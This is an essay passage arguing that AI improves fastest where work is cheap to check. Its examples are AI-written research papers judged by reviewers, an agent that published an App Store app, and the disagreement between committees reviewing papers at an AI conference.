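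Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models. Repeating one of the questions with another company's model produced nearly all the same failures, so they were not specific to one system. But some of the failures have little to do with how easy the work is to check. The agents left more than half their budget unused and ignored instructions about the paper's length, which anyone could have verified.

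This divide resembles the old one between deduction and induction, since proofs and chess are on the easy side of both. But whether the information settles the answer and whether someone can cheaply check an answer are separate questions:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information settles the answer | Whether a Lean proof is valid | Whether an opening move in Go is the best one |
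| Information leaves it open | Which word comes next in a recorded sentence | Whether a research question is worth a year's work |

The two divides don't coincide in the bottom left of the table, where problems require induction but come with answers. Predicting a word is induction, but the recording contains the answer. People have also supplied answers by labelling photographs and transcribing speech. A network can make millions of guesses from each of these sources and have every one corrected. Vision and speech recognition, which were among the worst failures of logic-based models, became some of the first great successes of learning.

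A messy task can also be easy to check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. The agent needed only one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The task involved many steps and an outside organisation, but success could be checked by seeing whether the app was in the store.

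If a lack of feedback holds models back, they should improve quickly wherever someone finds an easy and reliable way to score their work. Finding one will be hardest where experts disagree about what is good. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.
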